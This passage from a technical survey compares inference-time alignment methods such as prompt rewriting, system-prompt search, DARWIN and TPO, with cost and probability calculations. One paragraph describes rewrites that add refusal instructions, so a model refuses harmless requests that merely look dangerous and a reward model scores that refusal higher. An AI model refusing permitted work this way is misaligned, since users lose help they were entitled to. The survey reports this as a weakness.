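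With GPT-4 as the judge, BPO helped every model tested. Across four test sets, GPT-3.5 Turbo with BPO had a win rate 22 percentage points above its loss rate against the same model without BPO. The abstract reports this margin as a 22% increase in win rate, but it is the difference between wins and losses. The margin was 10.1 points for GPT-4 and 8.8 for Claude 2. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with BPO beat the 70-billion-parameter version without it by 11.9 points, but the 7-billion-parameter model with BPO lost to that version by 7.1.

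Song and colleagues object that BPO never defines what a better prompt is. Their own rewriter, P-Aligner, learns from prompts that a Monte Carlo tree search found. Each node in the tree is a complete prompt, and each branch applies one of ten principles, such as adding background information, improving the tone or asking the model to verify its solution. The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a prompt in the tree, using a rule like UCT with an exploration constant of 0.1.
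2. Have GPT-4 rewrite it according to a principle not yet tried there.
3. Have Llama-3.1-8B write three responses to the new prompt, and average their scores from a reward model. This average is the prompt's own reward.
4. Update the values of the prompts above it. The value of a prompt is the average of its own reward and the values of its children.

Every node is already a usable prompt, so the search needs no rollouts to a later endpoint. Song and colleagues ran it on 10,000 starting prompts, for at most 20 steps each, and kept the best and worst rewrites from every tree. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to favour the best ones.

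Three responses give a noisy estimate of a prompt's quality. If sixteen rewrites were equally good, the highest-scoring one would still appear about one standard deviation better than average by luck. But the search does seem to find real improvements, because longer searches produced better training data. With GPT-4-turbo as the base model, rewriters trained on 2, 11 and 20 steps of search won 23%, 53% and 58% of comparisons on average across four test sets. A rewriter whose preferred examples came from random nodes of the full trees won 49%, far more than BPO's 22%, so most of the advantage over BPO doesn't depend on picking the highest-scoring prompt in each tree.

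These comparisons were all against GPT-4o answering without a rewriter. With the original prompts, GPT-4-turbo won 7.5% of comparisons. Gemma-2-SimPO, a smaller model trained on preferences, won 62% with the original prompts, 67% with BPO and 77% with P-Aligner. Song and colleagues report average gains over BPO of 28.35 points for GPT-4-turbo and 8.69 for Gemma-2-SimPO. The average gains on the four test sets alone are 35.1 and 10.0 points, so the reported averages probably include the fifth benchmark, ArenaHard, where the gains would be only about 1 and 4 points. Song and colleagues confirm that refinement helped less on ArenaHard and suggest that its prompts were already specific and clear.

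Song and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with and without best-of-N, so its results are the most relevant to wasted search. The table gives the average percentage of wins against GPT-4o on the four test sets.

| Prompt | One response | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Rewritten by BPO | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Rewritten by P-Aligner | 23.2 | 31.6 |

Best-of-N added less than one point with the original prompts and more than eight with prompts refined by P-Aligner. A single response to a refined prompt also scored far higher than best-of-N on the original. But Song and colleagues don't state N, so the table doesn't show how much compute refinement saved.

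The search for training data may have used up to 200,000 rewrites and 600,000 responses. If P-Aligner saved 270 responses per query, as in the example with $p = 0.01$, it would take about 2,200 queries to save 600,000 responses. If it saved 3 per query, it would take 200,000. Once trained, P-Aligner took 108 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 5.3 seconds for running the tree search with GPT-4 on each new prompt, and the results were about as good. Running P-Aligner repeatedly on its own output brought no consistent improvement.

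### One instruction for every query

An operator can also leave the user's prompt unchanged and put a fixed instruction, or *system prompt*, in front of it, so that the search for a good instruction happens once instead of for every query. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called DRPO. For each test query, GPT-4-turbo chooses the criteria that matter, such as factuality or empathy, scores the response on them and suggests a better system prompt. A beam search keeps the best two prompts at each of 20 rounds and tries three revisions of each. DRPO also improves a set of worked examples, two of which accompany each query.

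DRPO's search for the system prompt takes 380 model calls, and improving 16 examples takes another 176. That is fewer calls than two queries at 299 samples each, although many of DRPO's calls go to a large and expensive model. With another version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DRPO raised the untuned Mistral 7B's score from 2.10 to 4.06 on a five-point scale. The instruction-tuned version scored 3.66 with a basic prompt. Singla and colleagues claim that DRPO lets untuned models outperform their tuned counterparts, but the untuned Llama 3 8B scored 3.88 with DRPO, below the tuned version's 4.07.

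Most of the improvement came from the examples. Mistral 7B scored 4.04 without the optimized system prompt, so the 380 calls used to optimize that prompt added only 0.02 points. The optimized prompt helped GPT-3.5 Turbo more, raising its score from 4.42 to 4.55.

*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) derives a system prompt from human preferences. The method starts with 20 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A language model proposes rules that could explain the preferences, and the system merges similar rules, tests them on other pairs and ranks them. Another model turns the best rules into a prompt of 150 to 300 words. The paper compares this method with DPO training on 1,000 pairs, or 900 for the smallest dataset, with Qwen 2.5 32B as the base model throughout.

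Krishnan and colleagues report that the instructions beat DPO on all seven datasets, winning 75% of comparisons on average. But the instructions and DPO did about equally well against the unmodified base model, winning 70% and 71%. It is odd that the instructions beat DPO so easily if both improve on the base model by the same amount. Inconsistent judging may partly explain this. For 13 to 25% of the test prompts in each dataset, the three verdicts formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Random verdicts would form a cycle 25% of the time.

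The choice of judge also affected the result. On a dataset of general requests for help, the instructions won 58% of comparisons with DPO when GLM-5.1 was the judge, but only 29% when Gemma was the judge in apparently the same setup. Against the base model, the instructions won only 55% of comparisons on this dataset, while DPO won 70%. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that the method suits narrow domains where a few rules can capture what people prefer. The rules can also be too narrow. One version of the instructions for this dataset included a rule to provide specific food recommendations, presumably because food came up in the 20 pairs.

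A fixed instruction adds little computation, since the base model can process it once for all of a query's candidates. The instruction can tell the model to be thorough or to admit uncertainty, but it can't fill in what is missing from a particular user's question.

### How close refinement can come to fine-tuning

Whether a better prompt can replace fine-tuning depends on how much the base model can do with the right prompt. Trivedi and colleagues address this mathematically. They compare the expected reward under refinement with the expected reward under $\pi^*$, the distribution that fine-tuning aims for in the KL-regularized objective. Let $\rho_0$ be the rewriter before training, and define

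$$R(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x')}[r(x,y)],$$

the average reward that responses to the rewrite $x'$ earn as answers to the original prompt $x$. If training penalizes the rewriter by $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from $\rho_0$, the best rewriter is

$$\rho^*(x'|x) \propto \rho_0(x'|x)\,\exp\big(R(x,x')/\lambda\big).$$

This is the same formula as for $\pi^*$, with prompts in place of responses and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

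Their main theorem limits how far refinement can fall short. Averaged over user prompts, the expected reward under $\pi^*$ minus the expected reward under the best rewriter is at most

$$r_{\max}\, d(\pi^*, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + r_{\max}\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \rho_0}\big[d(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x), \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x'))\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_0).$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $d$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The first term measures how far the base model is from the fine-tuned optimum, and no rewriter can reduce it. The second measures how much the untrained rewriter's prompts change the responses. The third reflects the benefit of training the rewriter.

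Refinement can do better than fine-tuning, because the theorem only limits how much worse it can do. The first section's example had three possible responses with base probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The expected reward is 0.35 under the base model and 0.81 under $\pi^*$ with $\beta = 1$. Suppose a rewrite changes the probabilities to 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, which raises the base model's expected reward to 1.20. If the untrained rewriter uses this rewrite half the time and otherwise keeps the original prompt, the best rewriter with $\lambda = 1$ uses it 70% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.95. Refinement therefore beats $\pi^*$ by 0.13 in this example, where the theorem's bound would allow it to fall short by up to 1.02.

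Refinement can get a higher reward than $\pi^*$ here because the comparison counts only reward, while $\pi^*$ must also stay close to the base model's answers to the original prompt. With a smaller $\beta$, the fine-tuned model could move further from those answers and get more reward. The result is useful mainly for showing what the gap depends on. Trivedi and colleagues also suggest that a moderate change to the rewriter can be enough to match fine-tuning, but the theorem doesn't show that the best rewriter changes as much as this would require.

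They trained two small rewriters with reinforcement learning and placed each in front of two base models. GPT-4 compared the answers with those from the same base model without a rewriter, on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. Refinement won 58% of comparisons on average and lost 29%, with a tie overall in one of the twelve settings. Average reward also came close to that of a fine-tuned model. However, the comparison with the base models may be unfair, because the baseline apparently received the instructions meant for the rewriter, which could have made its answers worse. One baseline answer in the appendix, to a question about heart surgery, begins by offering a refined version of the text for use by another language model.

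### When the rewrite changes the question

A rewriter can raise the reward by replacing the user's question with an easier one. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a particular blood-pressure medicine, and the rewriter turns this into a request to explain how ibuprofen works. The base model may write an excellent explanation without answering the user's question. A reward model that is given only the new prompt will still score the response highly. If it is given the original prompt, it may detect that the answer is missing.

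Another reason to score every response against the original prompt is that reward scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. If each response is scored against the rewritten prompt that produced it, the scores have no common scale, even when every rewrite preserves the original meaning.

The methods above differ in how clearly they meet this requirement.

| Method | What it changes | What guides the optimization |
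|---|---|---|
| BPO | The user's prompt | No reward model; ChatGPT sees the original prompt and two responses to it |
| P-Aligner | The user's prompt | Reward against the original prompt |
| Align-Pro | The user's prompt | Reward against the original prompt in the theory; unclear in the experiments |
| DRPO | The system prompt and examples | Scores against the user's own query |
| Spec Learning | The system prompt | Preferences between responses to the user's own query |

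P-Aligner meets the requirement during its search, but Song and colleagues don't say which prompt the judge saw in the final tests. If the judge saw the rewrites, which often ask for more detail, GPT-4o's answers to the original prompts would have looked incomplete. That might explain some of GPT-4-turbo's rise from 7.5% to 58%.

The examples in these papers show smaller changes of meaning. In the recession example, the user asked only about fiscal and monetary policy, but the longer answer also covered tariffs, financial regulation and economic forecasting. Another user asked who the lead singer of Aerosmith was. P-Aligner turned this into a request for information about the vocalist, and the base model added a paragraph on his voice and stage presence. BPO left the prompt unchanged, which was better for someone who only wanted a name.

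In an Align-Pro example, a user asked about common misunderstandings of the 2008 financial crisis. The rewriter added that the description should help train another language model, a purpose the user never mentioned. This purpose probably came from the rewriter's instructions, which said that the text would go to another model. The final answer was still about the crisis, and GPT-4 scored it slightly above the baseline, 8 to 7.5.

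Some changes are deliberate. P-Aligner's principles for harmful requests include adding an instruction to decline offensive content, so the new prompt may call for a refusal where the user asked for help. A reward model trained to reward safety will score the refusal higher even when it scores against the original prompt, and it may also do so when a harmless request looks dangerous. Scoring against the original prompt also does little to prevent unwanted detail if the reward model gives long answers higher scores. The Aerosmith answer is correct and relevant to the original question, so a reward model is unlikely to mark it down.

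## Searching over prompts first and responses second

In the earlier example, half of the rewrites misread the request, so an operator who drew all 29 responses from one rewrite failed about half the time. A two-stage search instead begins with a *coarse stage* that compares a few broad options, usually prompts, and then uses a *fine stage* to search over responses only within the options it keeps.

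### The general algorithm

1. *Propose.* A rewriter writes $M$ versions of the user's prompt. The original can be one of them.
2. *Score cheaply.* A scorer estimates how good the responses to each version would be. It may read only the prompt, or it may read a short trial response.
3. *Keep a few.* The search keeps the $K$ prompts with the highest estimates.
4. *Search the responses.* The base model generates $n$ responses under each remaining prompt, using best-of-N, beam search or another method. The reward model scores them all against the user's original prompt.
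5. *Feed back (optional).* The rewriter uses the scores or the responses to write new prompts, and the search returns to step 2.
6. *Return* the highest-scoring response from any round.

If generating and scoring one response costs 1, a rewrite costs $a$ and a cheap score costs $h$, then one pass costs

$$M(a+h) + Kn.$$

The coarse stage is worth running only if its low-compute scores help identify which prompts are likely to produce good responses. Suppose the rewriter writes eight prompts. Under two of them, a response is good with probability 0.2, and under the other six with probability 0.001. The operator has enough compute for 16 responses.

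| How the operator divides 16 responses | Chance of at least one good response |
|---|---|
| Two under each of the eight prompts | 60% |
| Eight under each of the two good prompts | 97% |
| Eight under a good prompt, eight under a bad one | 83% |
| Eight under each of two bad prompts | 2% |
| Eight under each of two prompts picked at random | 40% |

A scorer that always finds the two good prompts raises the chance of success from 60% to 97%. A scorer that picks prompts at random lowers it from 60% to 40%, because the search often discards both good prompts. Keeping more prompts protects against a poor scorer but leaves fewer responses for each.

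### Scoring prompts without reading a response

The scorer that uses the least compute is one that needs no response. *Aligning LLMs on a Budget* (Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, heuristic-guided inference-time alignment (HIA). A rewriter produces many versions of the prompt (N in the paper). A *heuristic reward model* takes each version, together with a label identifying the base model, and predicts the score that a response would get. Only the top K versions go to the base model. An ordinary reward model then scores the K responses and selects the best.

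The heuristic and ordinary reward models are both small, with 396 million parameters each. They are trained similarly, except that the label replaces the response in the heuristic model's input. In effect, the heuristic model learns what kind of response a particular base model tends to give to each kind of prompt. An operator who switches to another base model may therefore need new training data.

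HIA tries to match target scores instead of getting the highest possible reward. A user might want a verbosity of 1 and a coherence of 4, and the rewriter receives these numbers as input. Nakamura and colleagues tested two sets of objectives. The first, from a dataset of human ratings called HelpSteer, covers complexity, verbosity and coherence on a scale from 0 to 4. The second, from a dataset of Reddit posts called ComPRed, covers how far a response leans to the political left, center or right on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers drew targets at random and counted a success only when the response matched every target exactly. They also measured the distance between the scores and the targets.

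The main test used 128 rewrites and one response, with three runs of 100 prompts each. The table shows the percentage of exact matches. The "chance" column gives the calculated match rate for responses whose scores are unrelated to the targets.

| Targets | Chance | Original prompt | One random rewrite | Rewrite chosen by HIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, one | 20.0 | 21.7 | 24.0 | 31.0 |
| HelpSteer, two | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
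| HelpSteer, three | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Political, one | 16.7 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 20.7 |
| Political, two | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Political, three | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nakamura and colleagues emphasize the rise from 24% to 31%, a relative improvement of 29%. The rise is encouraging, but with about 300 prompts it is a little under twice its standard error. A random rewrite did hardly better than chance, even though the rewriter knew the target, so most of the improvement in that row came from selection. Selection had little effect on the political targets.

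The paper also adds the heuristic to beam search and to greedy search over prompts, in which the rewriter is given its earlier attempts and their scores. Across all three kinds of search, the heuristic increased exact matches in eight of nine HelpSteer comparisons. In the nine political comparisons, it increased them in only four, decreased them in four, and made no difference in one. But it reduced the average distance to the target in 17 of all 18 comparisons, so it seems to move responses in the right direction, though often not far enough for an exact match.

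The heuristic model receives the rewrite without the original prompt, so it can't detect whether the rewriter changed the question. In one example, the owner of a medical spa asks for instructions for using a particular device, and one of the top five rewrites adds a request about how to "set up the company", which the owner never mentioned. The ordinary reward model could detect this later, but the paper is unclear about which prompt that model receives. The formulas score the response against the rewrite, while the sample code passes in the original prompt. The choice of prompt makes little difference when the objective is verbosity, but it would matter a great deal for helpfulness.

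### What the rewrites cost

Nakamura and colleagues argue that HIA suits an operator who runs a small rewriter and pays for each call to a large base model. They treat scoring as taking no computation, which is nearly right. A 396-million-parameter model needs about a tenth as much computation to read 128 rewrites of 60 tokens as a 70-billion-parameter model needs to write a 500-token response. The computation needed for the rewrites depends on which model writes them. If a rewrite takes 0.01 times as much computation as a response, 128 rewrites and one response take as much as 2.28 responses. If a rewrite takes 0.1 times as much, the total is equivalent to 13.8 responses.

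In the main experiments, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote both the rewrites and the responses. A rewrite could have up to 256 tokens and a response up to 512, so a rewrite could take up to half as much compute as a response, and 128 rewrites plus one response could take as much as 65 responses. The example rewrites are shorter, at around 60 words, which suggests a ratio somewhat above 0.1. The experiments therefore show that the heuristic can pick better prompts, but not that it saves compute. With a 3-billion-parameter rewriter, each rewrite would take about 0.005 times the compute of a response, so 128 rewrites would take less than one response, but they might also be worse.

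The comparison with random selection is also generous to HIA. The random baseline writes 128 prompts and picks one blindly, which gives the same result as writing a single prompt. An operator without a heuristic would spend that money on more responses. At 0.01 per rewrite, the budget of 2.28 pays for two responses, each to its own rewrite. If every attempt had the same 24% chance of matching one HelpSteer target, at least one of the two would match 42% of the time, well above HIA's 31%. The real figure would be lower because some targets are harder than others, but HIA's advantage at equal cost is uncertain even with very cheap rewrites.

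A simple model shows how accurate the heuristic must be when the operator wants to maximize an ordinary reward. Suppose the heuristic scores and the rewards follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Choosing the best of $M$ prompts by the heuristic and drawing one response raises the expected reward by $\rho\,m_M\,\sigma$, where $m_M$ is the expected maximum of $M$ standard normal draws, as in the formula for best-of-N. For 128 prompts, $m_M$ is about 2.59. Drawing $n$ responses, each to its own random rewrite, and keeping the best raises the expected reward by $m_n\,\sigma$.

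| Cost of a rewrite | Total cost of HIA (128 rewrites, one response) | Responses to random rewrites for the same money | Correlation at which HIA breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.28 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 13.8 | 12 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 43 | 0.84 |

A correlation of 0.22 is a modest requirement, but 0.84 may be impossible for a scorer that reads only the prompt, because it can't predict how reward varies between responses to the same prompt. If that variation accounts for half of the variance in reward and differences between prompts account for the other half, even a perfect scorer has a correlation of only 0.71.

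### The best prompt depends on the number of samples

HIA helped most when K was small, but random selection began to do better as K approached 16. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the heuristic's errors and the greater variety of randomly chosen prompts explain the reversal. The heuristic predicts the reward of one response, so it tends to keep similar prompts that all do well on average, but with 16 responses, a few unusual successes matter more than a good average.

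Suppose rewards are normally distributed, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 under prompt A, and mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5 under prompt B. The formula for the expected maximum then gives the following expected reward for the best of $N$ responses.

| $N$ | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
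| 16 | 0.85 | 1.18 |

Prompt A is better with one or two responses, and prompt B is better with three or more. An operator who tests each prompt one response at a time will choose A, even if the search will later draw three or more.

The best plan also depends on the penalty for each response. If the penalty is 0.05 units of reward, the best plan is six responses to prompt B, for a net reward of 0.63. The best plan using prompt A is three responses, for a net reward of 0.52. If the penalty is 0.15, the best plan is a single response to prompt A, for a net reward of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for two responses to B. The operator has to choose the prompt and the number of responses together, because each choice depends on the other.

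Mahmud and colleagues' inference-aware prompt optimization (IAPO) chooses the prompt and the number of responses together. In their example with two questions, the better prompt changes when majority voting is used. The first prompt leads to the right answer 40% of the time on one question and 90% on the other, while the second does so 62% of the time on both. With one response per question, the first prompt is better, averaging 65% to the second's 62%. With ten responses and a vote, the first prompt falls to 63% and the second rises to 77%, because voting raises success rates that are above one half and lowers those below it.

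Each option in IAPO pairs a prompt with a sample count. Its value is the expected reward of the final answer minus a penalty for generating all the responses. Users can weight the objectives differently, for example by caring more about harmlessness than helpfulness, and IAPO finds the best pair for each set of weights.

There are many pairs. One of the test tasks has 20 prompts and allows up to 32 samples, which makes 640 options. The training algorithm, PSST (prompt scaling via sequential trimming), narrows them down as follows:

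1. Divide the training budget equally among about $\log_2$ of the number of options, rounded up. For 640 options this gives ten rounds.
2. In each round, draw responses for every surviving prompt at the largest sample count still in contention for it.
3. Reuse those responses to estimate the smaller counts. A set of 32 responses contains four separate groups of eight, so it gives four estimates of best-of-8. The same scores also serve every set of user weights.
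4. For each set of weights, discard the worse half of the options.
5. After the last round, keep the single pair that remains for each set of weights.

Mahmud and colleagues prove that the risk of discarding the best option falls exponentially as the training budget grows. The budget needed for a given level of confidence increases with the inverse square of the difference in value between options. Halving that difference therefore requires about four times the budget, although choosing the wrong option also does less harm when the two are closer in value.

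A shortcut called Top-K screening first spends a fifth of the budget on single responses and keeps only the K prompts that do best. An operator might need it because full trials of every prompt can exceed the budget. With 20 prompts and up to 32 samples each, trying every prompt once at full size takes 640 responses, but a training budget of 5,000 responses allows only 500 per round. By the published formula, PSST therefore can't complete one trial of each prompt in the first round. But screening with single responses can discard prompt B in the example above before the search has tested it with three.

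Experiments with Llama-3.3-70B on four real tasks and two synthetic ones confirm that this happens. Full PSST reached the best final result on four of the six tasks, while screening usually found good options sooner. Keeping only one prompt after screening, which means choosing the prompt first and the sample count second, was competitive only on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and did especially badly on summarization.

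Mahmud and colleagues report that choosing the prompt and sample count together yields gains of up to 25% over choosing them separately and up to 50% over optimizing the prompt alone. The 25% figure is better evidence for choosing them together. The prompt-only method always used one response, so part of the 50% gain comes from drawing more responses.

PSST searches before deployment. It chooses a prompt from a fixed list of instructions that ChatGPT wrote for each task, then uses the same prompt and sample count for every query from users with the same weights. It therefore needs little computation at query time, but generates as many responses for an easy question as for a hard one. For their experiments, Mahmud and colleagues generated 128 responses for every pair of prompt and query, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. An operator wouldn't need all of these responses, which were generated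 so that many algorithms could train on the same data.

### Changing prompts while responses are incomplete

A search can also judge prompts by the responses they produce, without waiting for those responses to end. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time Alignment with Reward-Guided Tree Search*, do this with an algorithm called DARWIN. They later published it at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, as *Reward-Guided Tree Search for Inference Time Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025). DARWIN explores by varying the instruction and exploits what it finds by copying the best partial responses over the weakest:

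1. Start an archive that contains only the user's instruction.
2. Draw an instruction from the archive and have the base model write five variations, which rephrase it or add detail.
3. Generate 40 tokens under each variation.
4. Score every partial response against the user's original instruction. Keep the best few and overwrite each of the others with a copy of one of them, chosen at random.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the responses are complete.
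6. Find the variations whose partial responses ranked near the top most often. Add those that beat the instruction they came from to the archive, then begin another cycle at step 2.

Scoring responses against the original instruction guards against drift. If a variation asks for a story about dogs when the user wanted cats, its partial responses should score badly and be discarded at the next replacement. Hung and colleagues therefore consider a separate check for drift unnecessary. That holds only if the reward model detects the change, and a subtle change may take more than 40 tokens to show.

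Replacing partial responses with copies of others makes it hard to tell which instruction led to a good response. In the published algorithm, a copied text continues under the instruction of the partial response it replaced, so a response can begin under one instruction and end under another. An instruction may therefore rank high because of a good opening generated under a different instruction. Counting how often each instruction ranks near the top reduces this problem, since a bad instruction should eventually worsen the texts continued under it.

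The main tests used AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests on which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The judge tends to prefer long answers, so the benchmark reports a length-controlled win rate as well as the raw one. The table separates DARWIN's two components. Every method except the single response starts 15 responses, and the variations come from three cycles of five.

| How the search explores | How it uses the reward | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Mistral-7B, raw |
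|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | None | 26.0 | 25.3 | 17.1 | 14.7 |
| Original instruction | Picks the best at the end | 29.9 | 30.7 | 25.4 | 22.9 |
| Original instruction | Replaces weak partial responses | 32.6 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 20.5 |
| Varied instructions | Picks the best at the end | 26.7 | 32.4 | 21.2 | 24.4 |
| Varied instructions | Replaces weak partial responses (DARWIN) | 30.5 | 33.9 | 26.1 | 25.4 |

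DARWIN beat best-of-15 on all four measures, but by less than a point on the length-controlled ones. On those, replacement without new instructions beat DARWIN by about two points for each model. Varying the instructions raised the raw win rate and lowered the length-controlled one, however the search used the reward. It also made the answers longer. With replacement, Llama's average answer grew from 1,715 to 2,211 characters.

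One-pass rewriters, whose prompts often ask for more detail, showed the same tendency. Some users want the longer answer, but these results aren't evidence that the prompt stage found better content. Replacement, the part of DARWIN that works on responses, accounts for the improvement that remains after correcting for length.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, DARWIN scored lower than best-of-15 with Llama (8.40 against 8.67) but higher with Mistral (8.24 against 7.91). Hung and colleagues also compared DARWIN with ARGS, the token-by-token method described earlier, but that comparison is not very informative because something had probably gone wrong with their version of ARGS. It scored 3.21 on MT-Bench with Llama, where a single ordinary response scored 8.1.

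DARWIN did better on models that already had preference training. For a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, the raw win rate was 36.4% for a single response, 42.0% for best-of-15 and 49.1% for DARWIN. For a version trained with SimPO, another preference-training method, the corresponding rates were 36.9%, 47.9% and 49.9%. Hung and colleagues reported only raw win rates for these models, so the improvements may again partly reflect response length.

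The comparisons give each method the same number of responses, but not the same amount of compute. Writing 15 prompt variations of 60 tokens each adds roughly an eighth to the base model's generated tokens. Scoring can add much more, because DARWIN calls the reward model after every block of 40 tokens, or twelve times for a 480-token response, while best-of-15 calls it once per response. If the reward model is as large as the base model and reprocesses each text from the start, DARWIN uses nearly four times as much compute as best-of-15, enough to generate and score about 57 ordinary responses. If the reward model caches its earlier computation, the extra scoring adds almost no compute.

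Longer blocks reduce this overhead and seem to improve the results. With blocks of 80 tokens, the DPO and SimPO models both reached 50.6%. *Reward Steering with Evolutionary Heuristics for Decoding-time Alignment* (Hung and Majumder, 2024) reports that longer blocks raised both the raw and the length-controlled win rates, and that block length was not tuned in the main experiments. The reward model probably judges an 80-token opening more reliably than a 40-token one.

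*Text2midi-InferAlign* (2025) applies the same approach to music. A language model writes variations of a caption that describes the desired piece, and a music model starts a piece from each. The search scores every piece against the original caption and regularly replaces the weakest ones. When it replaces a piece, it also keeps the captions that led to high scores, which DARWIN does not do.

DARWIN may also waste search by keeping the same number of partial responses from the first block to the last. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) criticizes DARWIN, ARGS and similar methods for spreading search effort evenly over the response, and proposes varying it from block to block.

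### Turning responses into new instructions

DARWIN's reward model can tell the rewriter that one response beat another, but not why. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, have the base model put the reason into words. Their method, TPO, starts with responses and works back to instructions:

1. Sample five responses to the user's prompt and score them.
2. Show the base model the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and ask why one is better.
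3. Ask the base model to turn this critique into instructions for improvement.
4. Sample five new responses that follow the instructions, and score them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 once, using the best and worst responses found so far. Return the highest-scoring response of all fifteen.

For example, when a user asked how to get water in the desert, the critique listed the better response's range of methods as a strength and the worse one's oversimplification as a weakness. The instructions were then to add more examples and explain the limits of each method. Li and colleagues call the critique a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient", by analogy with training. The analogy is loose because following the instructions is not guaranteed to raise the reward.

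In practice, feedback usually made samples more productive, at least with large models. Li and colleagues compared TPO, which samples 15 responses, with best-of-30 and best-of-60, using GPT-4 as the judge. TPO won 65.2% of comparisons against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60. It also generates two critiques and two sets of instructions, but the total of 19 texts is still well below 30. This is good evidence that feedback can help, although the judge may have favoured longer answers.

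The benchmark results suggest that TPO's gains came partly from longer responses. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without preference training, TPO raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.8% to 40.5%, but the length-controlled win rate only from 27.8% to 33.0%. Length can't explain all of the improvement, because accuracy on 500 MATH problems also rose from 61.8% to 71.2%. On two other test sets, which cover general preferences and safety, Li and colleagues measured quality with the same reward model that had guided the search, so improvement there was almost guaranteed.

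They also tested a simpler method that revised the best response without showing the model a bad one. It improved the model that had no preference training, but less than TPO did from the second round on, and it hardly helped models that already had such training. Contrasting a good response with a bad one apparently gives the base model more information about what the reward model scores highly than the good response alone does.

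TPO depends on the base model's ability to write a useful critique and follow it. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average reward fell from round to round. The returned response would suffer less than the average, because TPO picks the best response from any round, including the first five responses. But the later responses are then ineffective exploration, and drawing all fifteen from the original prompt would have worked better.

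Feedback also takes time. Best-of-60 can generate all its responses at once if the hardware allows. TPO needs seven generation steps in sequence: the first responses, then two rounds of a critique, a set of instructions and new responses. A user who is waiting for an answer may prefer best-of-60, even though it uses more compute.

Li and colleagues estimate that TPO uses about 9.3 quadrillion operations per query, assuming a maximum context of 4,096 tokens. Training the same model with DPO took about 72,840 quadrillion. They describe TPO as using far less compute, which is true for one query, but TPO's total exceeds that of the DPO training after about 7,800 queries. TPO therefore makes most sense when preferences change often.

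### Searching over plans

The coarse options can be short plans instead of prompts. The base model writes several plans for its response, and the search compares them before the model carries any of them out. A plan for the lease summary might list the rent, the length of the lease and the rules for ending it early. If another plan leaves out the rent, a scorer can detect that directly, whereas a rewritten prompt gives only indirect evidence of what the response will contain.

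Suppose a plan is good with probability 0.2, and a response that follows a good plan is good with probability 0.3. A response that follows a bad plan is never good. An ordinary sample then yields a good response with probability 0.06, and the operator needs 49 samples for a 95% chance of at least one. If each plan takes 30 tokens and each response another 500, the 49 samples take 25,970 tokens.

Suppose a scorer recognizes good plans perfectly. Sixteen plans include a good one 97% of the time, and eleven responses to the good plan include a good response 98% of the time, so the search succeeds about 95% of the time. It uses 5,980 tokens, 480 for the plans and 5,500 for the responses, which is less than a quarter of the original total.

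Sampling the plan and the response separately uses fewer tokens. Ordinary sampling has to get both right in the same attempt, and it writes 500 tokens even when the plan is bad. But if the scorer picks a plan at random, all eleven responses will follow a bad plan four times out of five, and the chance of success drops to about 20%. A reward model trained on complete responses may not score outlines accurately, so an operator should test it on plans first or generate responses from more than one plan.

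## Dropping weak partial responses early

An operator can choose good prompts or plans before the base model writes any of the response. Once writing begins, the text itself provides new information, and *pruning* uses it to stop responses that look unlikely to win:

1. Generate the openings of many responses, for example the first 50 tokens of each.
2. Score the openings.
3. Stop the responses with the lowest scores.
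4. Continue the others to the end, or to another round of scoring.
5. Score the complete responses and return the best one.

In the earlier example, 12 of 16 candidates went irreparably wrong within the first 50 of their 500 tokens. If a scorer detects those failures at token 50, the search generates 800 tokens for the 16 openings and 1,800 to finish the four sound responses, for a total of 2,600 instead of 8,000. The operator can keep the savings or use them to generate more openings. With 7,800 tokens, the base model can write 48 openings and finish 12 of them.

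Suppose that a quarter of all openings are sound, and that a response with a sound opening turns out good with probability 0.2.

| Search | Tokens | Sound responses finished | Chance of at least one good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 8,000 | 4 | 59% |
| 16 openings, perfect scorer keeps 4 | 2,600 | 4 | 59% |
| 48 openings, perfect scorer keeps 12 | 7,800 | 12 | 93% |
| 48 openings, half of the 12 kept are sound | 7,800 | 6 | 74% |
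| 48 openings, 12 kept at random | 7,800 | 3 on average | 47% |

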